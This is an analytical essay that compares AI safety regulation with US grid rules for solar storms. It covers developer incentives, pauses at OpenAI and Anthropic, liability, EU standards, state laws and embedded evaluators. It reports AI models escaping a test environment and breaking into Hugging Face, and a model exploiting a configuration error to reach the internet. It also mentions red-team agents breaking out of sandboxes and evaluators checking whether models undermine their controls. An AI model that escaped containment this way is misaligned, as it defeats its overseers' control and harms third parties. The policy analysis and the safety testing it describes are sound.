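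In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. Much of the industry had lobbied against it too. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on transparency. At most, the dispute over evidence delayed the transparency rules by a year and helped to defeat the stricter ones.

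The federal government has since intervened while experts still disagreed widely, so officials evidently didn't need a consensus on the odds to act. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the survey's definition because the models had already been released, and the restrictions on Fable 5 were short-lived (AI Safety Newsletter, 2026).

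Panellists who expected governments to wait longer gave other reasons. They thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not its release. High estimates can even speed up government action. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the odds of extinction suddenly became a question for lawmakers and investors. Three weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee.

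On this test, the comparison with the grid mostly fails. Developers have adopted some precautions without waiting for firm evidence, and California's delay over transparency was short. The measures that governments have held back are mainly expensive ones, such as an enforced slowdown, and whether those are justified does depend on how probable the harm is. This judgement is tentative because officials rarely say what probability they have in mind, and opponents of a rule can cite uncertainty when their real objection is the cost.

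## Who bears the cost of AI safety?

A utility that buys a blocking device loses only the money it spends, whereas a frontier AI developer that holds back a model can also lose customers to a rival that did not wait. This gives developers a reason to neglect safety that utilities don't have, though developers also have some reasons of their own to spend money on it.

### The developer's share of the loss

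A utility gains from protection when its share of the expected loss exceeds the cost. For a developer, the formula needs two more terms:

s × Δp × L + B > C + D

As in the utility's case, s is the company's share of the loss L, and C is the cost of protection. Δp is how much a safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster. B is what the developer earns if the safeguard also improves its product. D is the profit it loses by waiting while rivals carry on.

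Shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth, which limits the share of any damage that they can pay for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for $300 billion of damage in full. An epidemic that killed 800 million people would cost $8,000 trillion at the $10 million per life that US agencies commonly use, and the same company could pay at most 0.0125% of that.

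Both figures are upper limits, because victims would have to prove which model had helped the attacker and that its developer had been careless. Most of an AI company's value also comes from expected future sales, so much of it would disappear after a disaster, before victims could collect damages.

The cost of waiting can be estimated very roughly from OpenAI's accounts. The Chinese business news service Yicai reports that the company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second. If that growth depended entirely on new models, a two-week delay would leave revenue two weeks behind where it would have been:

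$1 billion × 2/13 ≈ $150 million a quarter, or $0.6 billion over a year

Society breaks even on the delay if it lowers the chance of a $300 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. A developer that would bear 5% of the loss needs a reduction of 4 points to break even. The true gap is probably wider, because much of the revenue the developer loses goes to a rival, which hurts the developer but costs society little.

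A regulated utility faces no such penalty, because its customers cannot leave and it can ask to recover its costs. But it also has little to gain from moving first, since better-protected transformers would not win it customers. An AI developer has no regulator to guarantee its income, though it sets its own prices and can raise capital. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, so its investors were already paying for much of what it did. According to Yicai, some of them were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

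A developer can also benefit from moving first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice attracts staff and rivals copy it to compete. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

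### What developers spend

Developers publish few figures on safety spending, and those few measure different things. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing power models use when they run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its computing the system covers. Monitoring would add about 2% to the company's total computing if the system covers a tenth of it, and about 10% if it covers half.

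In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received that much. Anthropic says it has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but that includes informing the public about them, and the company gives no figure.

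Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. This count misses unpublished work inside companies, gives a short article the same weight as a large experiment, and is now old.

Public funding is small by comparison. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. OpenAI takes in that much in under seven hours at its 2026 rate. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, more than a thousand times as much, but that covers health and curing diseases as well as resilience to AI. The foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so the money depends on the success of a company that creates some of the risk.

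These figures can't show underinvestment, since a company could spend 2% of its budget very well or waste 20% of it. But they make it hard to believe that anyone has worked out the right amount to spend.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold indefinitely.

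OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also decided not to bill customers for the monitoring. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join the pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

A company that looked only at D would not have paused alone. But OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. OpenAI would have borne an unusually high share of the next loss, so its pause is consistent with self-interest as well as with concern for others.

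The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's defences and one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Attackers could have used the Brotli flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Corrected versions of Brotli have since been released. OpenAI paid for the search, but everyone who runs Brotli benefits, much as a utility's neighbours benefit when it protects its transformers.

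By then the rivals had changed their position. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Endorsing it required little of them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

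It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. A pause in training costs less if the idle machines can serve paying customers, though OpenAI has not said whether they did. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also put off the company's stock market listing, citing safety work. But the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* that OpenAI's finance chief had already thought the company wasn't ready to list, because revenue growth was slowing and it had promised up to $600 billion for servers. Some readers quoted by Yicai wondered whether a safety pause might be a convenient way to explain a disappointing training run, and outsiders can't rule that out.

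### Anthropic waits too

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. No incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

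This is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a developer will accept a delay for safety, but it has weaknesses. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Investors also didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They may have expected the delay to cost little, hoped that Amodei's proposed law would also slow Anthropic's rivals, or been reacting to something else.

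Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The formula predicts this gap, because D is much smaller when every rival has to wait too. The gap suggests that a developer acting alone will accept perhaps a quarter of the delay it thinks right for the industry. However, Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

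### Liability and insurance

Courts can make developers bear more of the loss by ordering them to compensate victims. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. If the states win, developers will have more reason to prevent harms of that kind, which happen often enough for courts to deal with.

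Amodei wants to keep this liability whatever else Congress passes. He thinks that complying with an AI law should not protect a careless company from lawsuits, but also that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The main objection, which also applies to utilities, is that a court can act only after the harm and cannot collect more than the company has.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. When a careless act does modest harm but could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. If a lapse did $10 million of damage and carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million. However, the amount depends heavily on whose estimate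 of the probability is used. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and a difference that large would raise the added damages from $100 million to $3.5 billion.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay in advance, through premiums that rise with the risk. But the *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. It had also reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a thousandth of the damage in the internet takeover example.

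Insurers have reason to be reluctant. They have no record of large AI losses from which to set a price, and a single flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers on the same day, just as a solar storm could bring claims from half a continent. American nuclear operators deal with a similar problem by pooling their risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a fund, which brings the total to around $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. But the act also caps what operators owe, so the public would still bear the largest losses.

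### Levies, public testing and shared research

A levy on every developer would pay for safety work without putting any of them at a disadvantage. Electricity customers already fund NERC similarly, through charges on their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in more than $18 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a 1% levy on them alone would raise over $700 million a year. However, a levy on revenue charges careful and reckless companies the same rate, so it gives neither a reason to be more careful. A government could vary the rate with the risk, but it would then need the same disputed probabilities as the courts in Weil's proposal.

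Governments can also fund testing, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. A public tester has no product to sell, and its findings can help every developer. The objection is that taxpayers would be paying to examine a hazard that companies profit from, which is less fair than paying to prepare for a storm. Charging developers for the tests would answer this objection. Neither arrangement requires anyone to pay for fixing the faults, which may cost far more than finding them.

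Sharing research looks like the easiest of these measures, because once one company develops a method for detecting deception in a model, others can easily copy it. But this also means each company can wait for another to do the work. OpenAI plans to work with other laboratories on common standards, "with or without government support". Such standards could reduce this waiting if they require every participating company to contribute.

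Competing AI companies that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture is fair here, because established companies could use a common standard to keep out smaller ones. An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that the United States can slow down only as much as its lead over China allows.

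### Safety that sells

Much safety work is also good business. A model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts is worth more to customers, and better security stops rivals from stealing it. In the formula, B may exceed C even if the developer would bear none of a catastrophe's cost. This weakens any general claim that developers underinvest in safety. Developers may even spend more than enough on some kinds of safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from embarrassing the company.

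The claim is stronger for work that brings in no sales, such as looking for rare signs that a model is deceiving its makers, reporting flaws in other people's software, and above all waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic have done some of each, more than incentives alone would explain. But OpenAI waited only after its own models had caused trouble, and Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is far shorter than the one it wants for everyone.

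The comparison between AI developers and grid utilities holds on who bears the cost of safety, but imperfectly. Like utilities, developers pay most readily for safety that protects their own business, and neither courts nor insurers yet make them bear much of a catastrophic loss. Competition gives developers less reason than utilities to invest in safety when it causes delay, but more reason when customers or staff reward it. Developers probably underinvest in safeguards that benefit only outsiders, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

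## Who writes the rules for AI, and how fast?

Rules can make developers pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people, but someone has to write those rules and have the power to enforce them. For the American grid, the industry drafts the rules, and FERC can order it to draft one but can't write one itself. AI rules come from a wider range of groups, including European standards committees, independent experts, state legislatures and the developers themselves.

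### Europe's late standards

The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans, and another for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The high-risk rules have little to do with catastrophe, but Europe fills in their details through a process much like NERC's. The Act states each duty in general terms and leaves the technical content to outside bodies.

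Those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, includes people from industry, universities and campaign groups. Once a standard is finished, the European Commission checks it against the Act and can list it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that listing gives a standard "presumption of conformity", so the law presumes that a company following it complies. The Commission can refuse a weak standard, much as FERC can. Companies may also comply in some other way, which TPL-007 does not allow.

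The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and the two bodies missed that too. Euronews (2025) had already reported in April that the drafters did not expect to finish before 2026, so the extension was never realistic.

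In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The first, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The rest were still in development later that month.

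That first standard took three years and five months from the Commission's request, about as long as the first version of TPL-007, which took three years and four months from FERC's order to approval. By then, the European process had produced only one standard out of a large set.

Companies don't seem to have caused the delay on purpose. In 2024 the Commission's research centre, the JRC, found that committee members had struggled to agree even on what each standard should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, the size of the committee and legal requirements that no existing standard addressed. He also describes heated disputes over working methods and who could take part. A wide membership makes it harder for one group to control the committee, but it also slows agreement.

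The missing standards then delayed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Cooley says it came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

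Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives part of the reasoning, which was that companies should have the standards before they have to meet the requirements. That is fair to companies, but it also means that anyone who dislikes a requirement benefits when the drafting is slow. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, a power FERC lacks. The Commission chose to move the date instead, perhaps because writing them would have required the same scarce experts.

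Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry after receiving a complaint. The complainant had first asked the Commission about transparency rules and the mix of experts in JTC 21. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open. Popik had made a similar complaint about NERC.

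### The faster code of practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission has not requested standards. It relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. Work began in September 2024. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the experts finished on 10 July, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties for these models took effect. If they had failed, the Act would have let the Commission impose common rules itself.

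Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code gives signatories less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would, because following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The code, which developers did not write, requires each of them to write a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will manage severe risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the Commission's digital department, explains how one commitment works. A company must make someone responsible for each of four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The company chooses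 these people and must give them enough money, staff, information and computing power, though it also decides how much is enough.

The company also proposes its own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. This is like letting each utility choose its own benchmark storm. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge a weak framework. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, the maximum fine would be about $800 million at its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026.

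Postponing the high-risk rules did not affect these powers, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the AI Office could fine anyone. By October the Commission faced what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Asking questions is the mildest of its powers, but FERC had no comparable power over solar storm protection until 16 years after the Quebec blackout.

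### State laws and federal resistance

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

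New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and its main duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Developers write their own safety frameworks under both state laws and the European code, so they have more control over their rules than utilities do. NERC's standard may be mild, but every planner has to use the same reference storm, the same formula and the same 75 A trigger for a heating study. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set them. A developer can comply by making and keeping modest commitments, and stronger ones would expose it to more legal risk. The main pressure to promise more comes from publicity, since journalists, customers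 and staff can compare the frameworks.

The history of both bills also resembles that of TPL-007. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they do. The New York legislature first passed a version that prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the prohibition. NERC's drafts left out duties too, but FERC could order NERC to add them, and nobody has the same power over a state legislature.

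The penalties are also small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By contrast, a utility can owe more than $1 million a day for each violation of a NERC standard.

| Rule | Who drafts it | Who can compel | Who gets the evidence | Time to write |
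|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL-007, first version | Industry, by vote | NERC and FERC | Regulators and some other grid companies | 3 years 4 months |
| EU high-risk standards | CEN and CENELEC | National authorities, from December 2027 | Authorities, on request | 3 years 5 months for the first |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, then each developer | AI Office, since August 2026 | AI Office | 9 months |
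| SB 53 | Legislature, then each developer | California's attorney general | State emergency office, and the public in part | 9 months |
| RAISE Act | Legislature, then each developer | New York's attorney general | New state office, and the public in part | 9 months, before amendments |

The times for TPL-007 and the high-risk standards include review by a regulator. The rules in the last three rows took less time partly because they leave the hardest technical choices to the developers. A legislature can quickly require a company to have a threshold, but deciding where to set it is the kind of work that took NERC and JTC 21 years.

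At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models and develops guidelines. It was set up to work through voluntary agreements with developers, so it resembles NERC, whose reliability standards were only advisory before 2005. The government can also issue emergency orders, as it did in 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. But an order about particular products doesn't set requirements for other developers.

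Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a proposal to replace them with a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override would have to come from Congress. In April 2026 Transformer reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing an AI bill and that Representative Sam Liccardo had declined to co-sponsor it. Amodei was still asking for federal legislation at the end of November.

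The argument for a single national law is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The danger is that Congress might remove the state duties before agreeing on a replacement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

State officials receive incident reports but depend on what developers tell them. SB 53 keeps those reports out of public records and lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. In autumn 2026, two developers offered outsiders a closer look.

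Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving staff from METR access similar to an employee's. Amodei had promised this in September, and Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said that publishing some safety-relevant information would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact sensitive findings.

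On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

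METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study from earlier in the year, had much less redacted. It examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November study concerned how Anthropic improves its models. Those methods are its most valuable secrets and could be dangerous to spread, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Unfortunately, the redacted material is also what would most help outsiders judge whether METR was right, especially since METR says much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

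OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
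- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

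Several researchers told NPR that the programme offered much less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise but welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily.

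Disagreements between an evaluator and a company are a harder problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can remove its evaluators. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. This doesn't show that its findings are biased, and its November study was inconvenient for Anthropic.

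FERC and NERC can inspect any utility's repair plan, but the public never learns what is in it. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic but can't order the company to do anything. The AI Office could combine the two approaches, because the Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and gives it the power to act on what they find.

### Could AI have its own NERC?

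Covino, Google and Mark Thomas have each proposed an industry body, modelled on NERC or the stockbrokers' regulator, FINRA, that would write rules for AI under a federal agency's supervision. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would instead have let the state approve several private organisations to certify AI developers as safe. The original version would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year.

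Supporters of these plans argue, with some justification, that specialists can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer set its own thresholds, whereas an industry body could at least set common ones. NERC set a common benchmark for solar storms that held up reasonably well against independent estimates, and it met FERC's deadlines.

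The objection is that companies would write lenient rules for themselves. Grid companies did this mostly by weakening what a company had to do after finding a problem, and much less by distorting the science. An AI industry body might therefore write good tests for dangerous abilities without requiring developers to delay a model that fails them. Its members would have the most reason to resist that requirement, because delay is the most expensive safeguard for a developer.

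Regulatory capture could also be easier with AI. NERC's solar storm standard covers more than 2,000 companies and public agencies, but a body for frontier developers might have fewer than ten members. They would be rivals, which could help if each wants strict rules for the others. But they could just as easily agree on rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, can add to, delete from or cancel FINRA's rules itself, whereas FERC cannot rewrite NERC's. With that power, FERC could have put repair deadlines into TPL-007 in 2016 instead of waiting two years for NERC to submit its next version and win approval. A self-regulating body for AI would be much safer under the FINRA model than the NERC model, provided the agency overseeing it employed enough experts to know when to intervene.

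SB 813 would have been weaker than either model in one respect. It would have let developers choose among competing certifiers, and a certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Supporters hoped competition would produce better tests, which it might have done, but only if the state withdrew approval from certifiers whose clients caused harm. For rare catastrophes, the state would learn which certifiers were too lenient only after the harm was done. The bill's promised defence in court would also have reduced the share of a loss that developers bear.

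### Deadlines, powers and the pen

How fast rules get written seems to depend more on whether someone will enforce the deadline than on who drafts them. CEN and CENELEC missed both of their deadlines, and lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. NERC met its deadlines under an order from a regulator that could penalise it. The experts who wrote the European code finished slightly late, knowing that the duties would start in August whether or not the code was ready.

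Who drafts the rules affects what they require more than how fast they are finished. Industry drafting weakened TPL-007 until FERC intervened, and the AI rules that governments finished quickest leave the most to developers. A regulator can make up for weak drafting only if it can see the evidence and change the rule. The AI Office has much of that power over developers' frameworks but has barely begun to use it. The American state laws mostly let officials punish a company for breaking its own promises.

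AI rules therefore resemble the grid rules in strength, but governments imposed them sooner. The European duties on general-purpose models began less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the first mandatory procedures for solar storms came 25 years after the Quebec blackout. But the early start will have gained AI regulators very little if they take as long to correct the frameworks developers are writing now as FERC took to correct TPL-007.
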